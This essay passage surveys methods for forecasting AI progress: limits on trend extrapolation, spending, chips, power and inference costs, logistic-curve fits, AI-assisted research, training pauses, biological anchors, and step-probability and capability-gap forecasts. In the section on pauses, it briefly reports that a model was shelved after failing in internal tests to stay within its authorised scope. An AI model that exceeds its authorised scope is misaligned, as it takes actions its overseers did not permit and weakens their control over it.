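Forecasters who allowed for a ceiling often set it too high. Hetman reproduces a chart of the speed of US combat aircraft that shows an exponential trend beside a logistic curve, which levels off at orbital velocity, 17,400 miles per hour. The F-35, the newest American fighter in wide service, reaches about 1.6 times the speed of sound, slower than the F-4 Phantom of around 1960.

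Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, explains why the practical limit was so much lower. Near the speed of sound, the power an aircraft needs rises sharply. The supersonic airliner Concorde used several times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as slower aircraft, and it ran at a loss despite premium fares and large subsidies. Engineers could build faster aircraft, but few passengers would pay what the extra speed cost.

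Ayres also uses petrol refining to show how a steady trend can hide rising costs. The first process for cracking heavy oil into petrol, in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop. The next three, introduced in 1922, 1936 and 1942, improved performance by 22, 35 and 25 per cent over their predecessors, but cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million. Performance did not improve after 1942, yet a forecaster who had plotted only performance up to that year would have seen no sign of trouble.

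The growth trend in processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second, ended for a similar reason. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 megahertz in 1978 and its fastest Pentium 4 at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a doubling every 2.7 years. At that rate, chips would have passed 600 gigahertz by 2024. Intel's fastest desktop chip that year reached 6.2 gigahertz, and only in short bursts. Faster switching produced more heat than anyone could remove cheaply, so designers put several processors on each chip instead, and the amount of computation per chip kept growing. Clock speed describes how a chip works, so its trend could end while chips kept doing more for their users.

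But a forecaster who looks for barriers will also see some that don't exist. In the same 1987 report, Ayres wrote that the progress of chess computers had slowed and that nobody was still predicting when they would catch up with the best human players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion ten years later. A slowdown is a reason to look for a cause, but if the forecaster can't find one, the slowdown is only weak evidence that progress will stay slow.

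### Ayres on economic growth

Ayres applied the same scrutiny to the trend he had once defended. His 2006 paper lists seven sources of past economic growth. He judged that rich countries had largely used up four of them, namely specialisation, trade, the movement of unpaid household and farm work into the paid economy, and investment. He thought two others, borrowing from the future and consuming natural resources, were approaching their limits. The seventh was improvement in converting fuel into useful work, and most of those gains had come before 1970. His growth model, which reproduced US output from 1900 to 1998, led him to conclude that growth was almost certainly slowing and might soon stop.

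The US economy has grown by about 2 per cent a year since then, compared with more than 3 per cent in the preceding half-century. So Ayres has been right so far about the slowdown, but he was wrong that growth might soon cease. He was also wrong that oil prices would fall only if demand did, which he said would take a major recession. Prices did collapse in the recession of 2008, but they more than halved again after mid-2014, largely because American producers had learned to extract oil from shale. His case for a break in the trend was itself a component-level forecast, and it omitted shale extraction.

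### The inputs behind the AI trend

Hetman advises analysts to "get behind the trend" by identifying the main factors that produced it and treating a change in any of them as a warning. For AI, these factors include money, chips, electricity and the cost of running the models. Better algorithms also matter, but forecasting them requires a judgement about techniques.

Spending has the clearest limit. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, up 77 per cent from $410 billion, according to a count that Tom's Hardware published after the first-quarter results. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring their annual spending to $7.1 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of today's US economy. The growth rate will almost certainly fall before then.

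How much a spending limit would slow AI progress depends on what else is growing. Suppose progress depends on the number of doublings of computation, and chips deliver 40 per cent more computation per dollar each year. With spending growing 77 per cent a year, computation doubles 1.3 times a year. If spending growth drops to 20 per cent, computation doubles 0.75 times a year, so the progress that comes from computation continues at 57 per cent of its former pace. Because performance would still be rising, a forecaster should usually represent a spending limit as a change of slope rather than a ceiling.

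Chip sales are growing at a similar pace. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, had revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, up 106 per cent from a year earlier, Fortune reported. The company expected $108 billion for the next quarter, according to HotHardware. That quarterly growth would compound to about 59 per cent a year, although companies often beat their own guidance. Revenue also rises when prices do, so counting chips, where possible, is a better way to forecast how much computation is coming.

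Power is a more local problem, because a data centre needs a connection to a grid that can supply it. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the largest site doubled in power every year, it would need 15 gigawatts by 2030, two thirds of the capacity of the Three Gorges Dam, the world's largest power station. Developers can reduce the power needed at any one site by spreading their work over several.

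None of these figures suggests a stop within the next year. Data centres take a year or more to build, so much of the money committed in 2026 will pay for computation that becomes available in 2027 and 2028. Hetman describes a method that uses such delays to predict one series from another that leads it, but warns that the length of the delay is hard to establish. For AI, orders and construction give perhaps two years' notice of a slowdown in computation, and very little information about 2030.

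### The cost of running the models

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. Ord has argued that much of the recent improvement came from letting models compute for longer on each answer. Developers pay for a training run once, but the longer computation adds a cost every time the model is used. Epoch AI has found that the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance is falling quickly, which is evidence against a slowdown.

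These findings are compatible because prices fall for abilities that already exist, while Ord is concerned with the cost of the newest ones. For a forecast of the record, the important quantity is the cost of a task at the edge of a model's time horizon, relative to what a person would charge for it.

Cost could become a limit if the cost of a run grows faster than the horizon. Suppose, using invented figures, that a successful run at today's horizon costs $5 per hour of human work replaced, and a person costs $100 an hour. If the cost of a run doubles whenever the horizon doubles, the hourly cost stays at $5. If it grows by a factor of 2.8 with each doubling, the hourly cost rises by 41 per cent each time and reaches $100 after 8.6 doublings, or about three years with a doubling time of 131 days. Lower prices could prevent this, but prices would have to fall by 62 per cent a year to keep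 the hourly cost steady.

So the disagreement depends on how steeply the cost of a run rises with task length, and on whether prices for frontier tasks fall faster than that cost rises. A chart of time horizons cannot settle either question, because it records whether a model finished the task but not what the attempt cost.

### A slowdown forecast from counting AI systems

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, offer a formal argument that AI progress is about to slow. They describe AI as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of technology:

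L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Here aᵢ is the ceiling of wave i, mᵢ is its midpoint and wᵢ sets how long it lasts. Jin and colleagues fitted three waves to the cumulative number of famous AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The third wave, deep learning, has its midpoint in mid-2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental innovation starts a fourth. The curve explains 99.96 per cent of the variation in the data, compared with 94.5 per cent for an exponential. A separate fit to the number of AI papers on a preprint server gives a midpoint in late 2024.

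Neither the count of AI systems nor the count of papers measures what AI can do. GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra would each add one to the count of systems. If developers built fewer but much better models, that count would level off while capability rose faster than before. The paper count is even further from measuring capability, since it reflects how many people work on a subject and how often they publish.

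The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. Many smooth curves will closely follow a cumulative count, because it can never fall and changes little from one year to the next. And the data end in 2023, when the third wave had reached only 42 per cent of its fitted ceiling, which is too early to estimate the ceiling reliably. The bias that Wagenvoort found in standard fits would make the estimate too low.

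Jin and colleagues also fitted the model separately to systems from universities, from industry and from collaborations between the two. The third-wave midpoints for these groups are 2017, 2022 and 2021, all earlier than the 2024 midpoint for the total. The groups' ceilings add up to about 1,190 systems, against 1,665 for the total. Systems from other sources may account for some of the gap, but a forecaster who added up the three groups would expect a noticeably earlier slowdown than one who used the fit to the total.

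The model's forecast that progress will fade follows from its structure. It adds up three waves and includes no fourth, so the total has to level off eventually, whatever the data. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that new waves have overlapped with old ones in the past, and they expect another breakthrough. This weakens their conclusion that a singularity, an explosive growth in machine intelligence, is not foreseeable. An envelope forecaster would accept their description of each wave and project further waves.

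However, rapid progress since 2024 does not refute their dates. With the fitted parameters, the yearly increase should still be about 94 per cent of its peak in September 2026, falling to roughly 70 per cent in 2030 and 30 per cent in 2035. A fair test would fit the same kind of curve to a measure of capability and need several more years of data.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A projection can also underestimate progress because the technology starts to improve its own development. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern", but Help Net Security reported that more than half of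 the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

If AI takes over a share a of research work and completes it in no time, the remaining work limits the speed of the whole:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − a)

A share of 26 per cent gives a speed-up of 1.35, a share of half gives 2, and a share of 90 per cent gives 10. The speed-up is therefore modest for a long time and then very large. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which is more than this formula gives for the current share. This may be because AI also speeds up the work that people lead, or because the company had more computation and better ideas.

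A one-time speed-up makes the line steeper, but acceleration continues only if research effort grows faster with each improvement than the effort needed for the next one. Suppose every doubling of the time horizon takes 20 per cent more effort than the last. If better models raise effective research effort by 10 per cent per doubling, each doubling still takes about 9 per cent longer than the last. If they raise it by 30 per cent, each doubling takes about 8 per cent less time and the curve bends upwards. Refining followed the first pattern, since better petrol did not speed up research on cracking. Better AI can speed up AI research, but experiments still need computation, which AI cannot supply by writing code faster.

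In September 2026, Exame reported on a paper in which more than 20 researchers say that some tentative extrapolations point to automation of months-long research projects by mid-2028. A forecaster who used this to justify a steeper trend would be supporting one extrapolation with another, as Stine mistakenly did with energy. Direct evidence would be better, such as a sustained fall in doubling times after allowing for growth in computation.

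### Trends that people decide to stop

In March 1971 the US Congress ended funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner, which was designed to fly at Mach 2.7 and would have continued the trend in airliner speed. A curve fitted to earlier speeds could not have predicted the vote.

OpenAI made several such decisions in 2026. It paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models and, according to the Associated Press, said training would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

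A two-week pause is hard to see in the data because, at 14 ECI points a year, it sets progress back by about half a point. Shelving a release affects the public series more, but less than one might expect over a few months. Epoch's range for the record at the end of 2026 is 166 to 176. GPT-6 Astra has already reached 167, so the record would fall within that range even if nobody released a better model before then. If the record were still 167 at the end of June 2027, it would be about ten points below the trend.

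One company's pause stops the record from rising only if its competitors pause too or are too far behind to overtake it. Internal models can keep improving during a pause in releases, whereas a pause in training holds back both internal and released models. The forecaster should therefore leave pauses out of the growth rate and add them as a separate event, with a probability and a length. If she gives a general six-month pause a 20 per cent chance, the most likely date doesn't move, but a fifth of the probability shifts six months later. Changing the growth rate instead would wrongly apply a small delay to every outcome.

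### Ability and output

An accurate projection of a measure can still mislead someone who cares about its consequences. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), as described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent and downloads showed no corresponding increase.

The formula for partly automated research, adjusted for a finite speedup, offers one explanation. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and writing code is 36 per cent of the work behind a release, releases rise by 30 per cent. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56 per cent, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and deal with users. The activity measure may also be inflated, since an AI tool can produce more code for the same result. The lack of extra downloads suggests that some of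 the new releases were of little use, or that users' time is limited too.

The gap may narrow as firms reorganise around the tools, but applying the doubling time of the software horizon to software output would still be wrong. A forecaster who needs to predict output should build a separate series for it, and use the capability trend only to judge when a particular obstacle might disappear.

### A checklist

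1. Extend each input to the forecast date at its recent rate. If the result is implausible, lower the growth rate from the year when it becomes so.
2. Estimate the level beyond which users would not pay for further improvement, as well as the physical ceiling.
3. Look for another measure of the same function. If the two have separated, find out which one users care about.
4. Note what each record cost per successful task, and compare it with the price of human work.
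5. Before accepting a fitted ceiling, remove the last few years of data and see how far it moves.
6. Expect continued acceleration only if doubling times keep shrinking after allowing for extra computation.
7. Give a pause its own probability and length.
8. State whether the forecast is about what AI can do in a test or what people will produce with it.

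## Making the component-level forecast

A component-level forecaster first chooses how to divide the question. She can estimate which inputs a system needs and when developers will have them, multiply the probabilities of all the steps that must succeed, or list the abilities that today's systems lack and estimate how long each will take. The best-known examples forecast larger events than the month-long software job, and each defines its event differently, so their dates are not directly comparable.

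### From inputs: biological anchors

The oldest forecasts from inputs compare computers with brains. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Hans Moravec based his predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the number of operations per second a human brain performs. In 1988 he expected AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s.

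Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked instead how much computation it would take to train such a system. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she explained on AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. She first estimated the training compute that the methods of 2020 would need, using the formula

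training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per second of human-speed thinking. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁶ operations, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, which is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. K and α, which come from experiments with smaller models, convert the number of parameters into a number of training examples. H, the effective horizon length, is how much thinking time one training example takes. It might be a second for predicting the next word, and months or years for learning to run a long project.

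The result lies between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ operations, depending almost entirely on H. The lower figure is for about 10¹⁵ examples of one second each, and the higher is for the same number of examples of 10⁷ seconds (about four months) each. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible.

She put 65 per cent of her weight on short, medium and long versions of this calculation. Another 25 per cent went to three other anchors: the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, the computation in all nervous systems over the course of evolution, and the computation needed to train a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The remaining 10 per cent allows for the chance that every anchor is far too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”*.

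### From a requirement to a date

The other half of the forecast is when anyone could afford that much computation. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists Cotra's main assumptions, including a 2022 update.

| Input | In 2025 | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion | Doubles every 2 years until 2040, then slows towards the growth rate of the economy |
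| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | Doubles every 2.5 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency | – | Required compute halves every 2 to 3.5 years |

Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year when

spending × operations per dollar × efficiency gain since 2020 ≥ compute required with 2020 methods

This example assumes a requirement of 10³⁴ operations, which corresponds to an H of about a quarter of an hour, and that better algorithms halve the compute needed every three years. In 2025, $1 billion buys 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations, which five years of better algorithms make equivalent to 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations with 2020 algorithms. Reaching 10³⁴ takes another 19.7 doublings. Growth in spending adds 0.5 doublings a year, cheaper hardware 0.4 and better algorithms 0.33, so the requirement is met about 16 years later, in 2041.

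Cotra did this for the whole range of requirements. Her best-guess inputs gave a probability of 8 per cent by 2030, 46 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. She put her own median at 2050. The essay *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists a median of 2090 from her conservative inputs and 2040 from her aggressive ones.

Using other people's inputs changes the model's answer by decades. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, to forecast several of these inputs. Their median forecasts were that the largest training run by 2024 would cost $35 million and that spending would then double only every 8.4 years. Hadshar found that Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 with these inputs. By the time Hadshar published this in July 2023, developers had spent more than $35 million on a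 run. But the superforecasters' forecast for algorithmic progress, that the required compute would halve every 1.6 years, was more accurate than Cotra's.

### What Cotra changed, and what she missed

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. She changed the target much more than the growth rates, and the most important reason she gave was a lower bar for the event. She had been imagining a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She now thought automating most of the work in AI research would be enough, because a field that moves ten times as fast would cover ten years of remaining work in one. She also thought such a system might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short values of H more plausible.

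The growth rates were the larger problem. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, compares the inputs with data collected by Epoch AI. Cotra's forecasts for the growth of spending and the fall in hardware prices were close. Her main error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30 per cent a year but which improved by about 200 per cent, or threefold. She also left out the trend towards longer training runs, a smaller error. Effective compute, which counts both more computation and better use of it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold her forecasts implied. After five years, that is a difference of about 230 times, and algorithmic efficiency accounts for roughly three quarters of it on a logarithmic scale.

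Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. They found that matching the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 program, took 44 times less computation by 2019, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a system that does not exist yet, and that progress might require solving several partly independent problems.

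This argument was reasonable but pointed in the wrong direction. Astral Codex Ten explains that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains.

To see how much the error matters, we can keep everything else in the example with 10³⁴ operations and change only this input.

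| Gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | Basis | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold | Compute halves every 3 years, within Cotra's range | 2041 |
| 1.68-fold | Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted | 2036 |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI's estimate for language models | 2030 |
| 6-fold | Estimate from benchmark scores | 2027 |
| 16-fold | Low estimate for catching up with older models | 2025 |
| 60-fold | High estimate for catching up with older models | Before 2025 |

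Cotra's cautious adjustment accounts for about half of the 11 years between the first row and the third, and the image-classifier data accounts for the rest. The other inputs matter much less. For example, a comment on *Takeoff speeds update* cites Epoch's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost $400 million to train. Using that figure instead of $1 billion delays the 2041 date by about a year and the 2030 date by six months.

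*Takeoff speeds update* reruns a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023 as a successor to Cotra's. Davidson's model includes the effect of AI on AI research, and its original version gave 2040 for full automation of the economy. Epoch's faster input growth alone moves this date to late 2034. The rest of the shift, to about 2030, comes from assuming that systems in 2024 could already automate around 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. That assumption is much harder to check than spending or hardware prices.

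The retrospectives can assess Cotra's inputs but not her date of 2050, because transformative AI has not arrived. They call that date too late mainly because newer forecasts give earlier dates, but many of those forecasts use the same kind of model with updated inputs. In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues put the central estimates of compute-based models in the 2030s and recommend independent tests of the models' assumptions.

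We have also learned little about the anchors. Astral Codex Ten argues that METR's results rule out the shortest one, since models can already do tasks that take people seconds or hours. But METR measures the length of tasks that a finished model can do, while Cotra's H describes the examples used to train it. In the example above, with efficiency tripling each year, the largest training run reaches 10³¹ operations only during 2026, so the shortest anchor has barely been tested.

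In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the model as a way to set limits on the date. Wider ranges for its inputs would have made it better at this. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra used single values for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency, which made the model overconfident. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed that a model that looks complicated could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. He was mainly worried about hardware prices, but also cited algorithmic progress.

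Still, forecasters can use the inputs to estimate things they can't get from a performance trend, such as the effect of spending no longer growing. The yearly number of doublings would then fall by 41 per cent with Cotra's efficiency assumption but by only 20 per cent with a threefold yearly efficiency gain. A chart of time horizons would look the same in both cases until spending stopped growing. A forecaster who thinks algorithms improve quickly should therefore worry less about the limits on spending.

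### Three, six or sixty times a year

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency still differ by a factor of twenty. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that, among models published between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, an almost threefold reduction each year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly reduction of between 1.8-fold and 5-fold.

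Estimates from benchmark scores are higher, at about sixfold a year in Ho and colleagues' work on the index behind the ECI. Benchmark scores rise with improvements that have little effect on predicting text, such as training a model to follow instructions or reason before answering. The compute used for this later training is often missing from the compute figures, so when a developer uses more of it, some of the gain looks like it came from a better algorithm.

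*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) gives the highest figures. It estimates that once some model has reached a level of capability, the compute needed to match it falls between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. Later developers have a large advantage because they know the result is possible and can train a small model on the outputs of a bigger one that has already achieved it, which the first developer to reach that level could not do.

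For this reason, a catch-up rate does not belong in Cotra's formula. With a 16-fold gain, the example would have put transformative AI in 2025, so either the requirement of 10³⁴ operations is much too low or the compute needed for new abilities does not fall nearly that fast. The catch-up rate is useful for predicting how soon smaller developers will match today's best models. For predicting when an ability will first appear, a range of about threefold to sixfold is more reasonable, and even this range moves the date in the example by three years.

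### From necessary steps: Allyn-Feuer and Sanders

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely* (Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, 2023) was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, the funder where Cotra worked. It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. It lists ten steps that must all succeed by 2043 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. The last column below shows what the overall probability would have been if that row's step were certain.

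| Step | Probability | Result if certain |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 0.7% |
| Invent a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 1.0% |
| Cost of running AGI falls below $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% | 2.5% |
| Invent and scale cheap, good robots | 60% | 0.7% |
| Massively scale production of chips and power | 46% | 0.9% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.6% |
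| Avoid derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 0.4% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | 0.6% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| Avoid derailment by severe depression | 95% | 0.4% |

The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4 per cent, and no single estimate accounts for it. Even if the least likely step, cheap operation, were certain, the product would rise only to 2.5 per cent. The geometric mean of the ten probabilities is 58 per cent, and it would have to be about 79 per cent for the product to reach 10 per cent.

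Three years later, no step has clearly failed, but none of the required advances is complete. Progress has been greatest on algorithms and cost. *Takeoff speeds update* cites METR's finding that models from late 2024 matched about four hours of human work on AI research problems at roughly a tenth of the cost. The 16 per cent estimate now looks too low, although this finding doesn't establish that AI could do all valuable work for under $25 an hour. The evidence on learning is mixed. One training run can teach every copy of a model at once, but a deployed model still doesn't learn a job over several months as a new employee would.

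Robots are much further behind, judging by METR's estimate of about two minutes for making coffee. Spending on data centres has risen faster than most people expected in 2023, though the output Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had in mind would be far larger. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were delays caused by AI itself, but they lasted only weeks or months, and the forecast has 17 years left.

Even if a reader now considers the first three steps certain, the probabilities of the other seven multiply to only 10.4 per cent. Someone impressed by progress in software could therefore accept all the recent evidence and keep a low forecast. The dispute would then be mostly about robots, factories and politics.

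The probabilities for robots and factories are the easiest to challenge, because they are supposed to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. In that case the world already has cheap AI that learns faster than people and could help to design robots and build power stations. If we raise the probabilities of the first five steps to 90 per cent each and leave the others unchanged, the forecast becomes 22 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply that mines and factories take years to build no matter who designs them. This disagreement is useful, and a single curve of AI performance would not have revealed it.

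The list is also specific to its event. An AI system could do a month-long software job without robots or an enormous increase in chip production, and it would still count if it cost $200 an hour. A forecaster who used the 0.4 per cent as a general judgement on AI progress would be including obstacles that don't apply to the event she is forecasting.

### From missing abilities: benchmarks and gaps

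A forecast from missing abilities estimates how long each ability will take to arrive instead of whether it will arrive by a fixed date. Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurković and the forecasting company FutureSearch (2025) used this method in the *Timelines Forecast* that accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*. They predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning a system that does the coding in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies.

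They began with RE-Bench, METR's set of difficult AI research engineering problems, and expected models to saturate it in 2026. A model that does well on RE-Bench still falls short of a superhuman coder, so they listed the remaining gaps and estimated how long each would take to close if AI did not speed up the work. Lifland's central estimates were roughly as follows.

| Gap | Months |
|---|---|
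| Doing much longer tasks | 18 |
| Handling large, complex collections of code | 3 |
| Working without feedback from outside | 6 |
| Managing several interacting projects | 1.4 |
| Learning skills specific to frontier AI development | 1.7 |
| Reaching the required cost and speed | 6.9 |
| Other difficulties not on the list | 5.5 |

Each estimate covers the extra time needed after the previous gaps have closed, so the forecaster can add them. The total is about 42 months, which would run from the middle of 2026 to the end of 2029. The model then shortens this to account for increasingly capable systems helping with the research, which gave Lifland a median of 2028. The ranges were very wide, and his 80 per cent range for longer tasks alone ran from 2 months to 12 years.

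The colleague in our first example listed three problems and took the longest estimate, six years, as his answer. That is correct if people work on all the problems at once. *AI 2027* instead assumes that later problems take extra time after the earlier ones. If all seven gaps could close in parallel, the total would be 18 months, the time needed for the longest. A component-level forecaster therefore has to say how work on her components overlaps, because the overlap can affect the forecast more than any single estimate.

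The most thorough criticism was *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* by titotal (2025), a pseudonymous physicist. Titotal objected mainly to the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take 10 per cent less time than the last. Such a curve soon becomes infinite, so the current horizon hardly affects the forecast date. The forecasters used this assumption in a separate projection of time horizons, but it also entered the gaps method through the estimate for longer tasks. Titotal added that the assumed help from AI did not fit past progress when projected backwards, and that the detailed simulation made what were mostly guesses look rigorous.

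Lifland replied that several of the criticisms were right, and he and his colleagues corrected parts of the model and its description. He defended accelerating growth with the infinite-horizon argument, which METR also considers good. He also argued that an explicit model based on judgement is better than judgement alone, since people will plan around some assumption about timing anyway.

Both are partly right. The list of gaps lets people argue about the feedback problem separately from the cost problem, and METR's later finding that models are weaker at judgement than at coding suggests that the feedback gap is real. But the data constrain only the starting point, when models saturate RE-Bench. Nearly all of the remaining 42 months come from opinion, even after thousands of simulations. The same group has since replaced the model, and in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)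 Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a similar event moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Ten domains and a short timeline

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) offer a more systematic list of abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten domains from a widely used psychological theory of human intelligence and score each out of 10.

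| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A straight line through the two totals rises by 12.5 points a year and reaches 95 in the second half of 2028. We should not trust this line, because it is based on only two points and the total cannot exceed 100. The total also rose even though three domains, memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, did not improve. If those three stayed the same and the other seven reached full marks, the total would stop at 77.

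In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, and Laura Hiscott forecast an early date despite the missing abilities. They judged that ordinary research and engineering would supply most of them. Only lasting memory, which would let a model keep learning from experience, seemed likely to need a breakthrough. They gave a 50 per cent chance that a system would score 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030.

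So a component-level forecast can give as early a date as a trend line. The date depends on how many components the forecaster counts as missing, how hard she thinks they are and how demanding the forecast event is. The event Khoja and Hiscott forecast required neither robots nor low costs, and a score of 95 would not mean that AI had transformed the economy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could accept that forecast in full and change only the first two or three numbers in their own.

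The equal weights make the total score less useful for forecasting useful work. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would score 90, yet might be unable to do a job that depends on remembering last month's decisions. The domain scores are more informative here than the total because they show which weak ability could limit the whole system.

But a score of zero does not always prevent a model from doing the job. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers compensate for missing memory by giving models very long inputs or letting them search stored documents. They regard this as a workaround that can hide the underlying weakness, but it might be enough for the month-long software job. The forecaster would need to test whether a model with good notes can pick up a project after several weeks. If it can, she should remove long-term memory from her list of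 obstacles, even though the model still scores zero on it.

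## Why component-level forecasts tend to come out late, and when they do not

A forecaster who assumes a capability requires solving long-term memory will predict too late a date for it if good notes turn out to be enough. Component-level forecasts can come out late for several other reasons, each only under certain conditions. Under other conditions, they come out early.

### Routes left off the list

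Suppose five research programmes are each trying to solve the memory problem, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of succeeding by 2030. The chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent. A specialist who follows only her own programme would put the chance at 20 per cent, or at 49 per cent if she knew about three of the five.

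This calculation assumes that any one programme would be enough by itself and that the programmes fail independently. In AI they often depend on the same thing, such as enough computation or a good way to score long tasks. Suppose there is an even chance that today's hardware is good enough for any of the programmes to work. If it is, each has an independent 40 per cent chance, and if it isn't, none can succeed. Each programme still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 67 to 46 per cent. If the five always succeed or fail together, that chance falls to 20 per cent, and the specialist's estimate is right.

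Somebody often knows about the missing routes. Alexander Graham Bell in Boston and Elisha Gray in Chicago filed documents claiming the telephone on the same day in 1876, and Ayres says many people who knew telegraph technology had anticipated it. He argues that people with technical expertise can foresee most major opportunities, though not their exact timing. But Gonod says nobody had envisaged the microprocessor. If Ayres is even partly right, a forecaster can still find some of the missing routes by asking specialists in neighbouring fields.

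### Reasoning training as a test

Reasoning models are a good test of this explanation because OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, after many forecasts had appeared. They rely on reinforcement learning and on test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on an answer.

Cotra's 2020 formula did not explicitly account for gains from letting a finished model think for longer, because doing so does not lower the training compute that the formula estimates. Her figure for algorithmic efficiency could have covered these gains, since it allows for better methods of any kind. But reasoning models do not explain why that figure was too low, because the threefold estimate comes from models published before reasoning models existed.

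*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) came closer to describing the route. It explained that machines mastered chess and Go quickly because trying a move takes almost no time and a simple function can determine who won. The game-playing program AlphaZero could therefore play 44 million games in nine hours. Reasoning training applies the same principle to mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. The paper described these conditions 15 months before the first reasoning models, but to explain why progress on self-driving cars was slow.

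The ECI gives an idea of how much this route mattered. The record was 130.0 at the end of June 2024 and 162.5 two years later. Models without reasoning have improved by about 6 points a year, so a forecast based only on them would have been about 142. Extending the whole record at its earlier pace of 8.3 points a year gives 147, which is also too low. Such a forecast assumes that new techniques will contribute at the same rate as in the past, and reasoning models contributed more than that.

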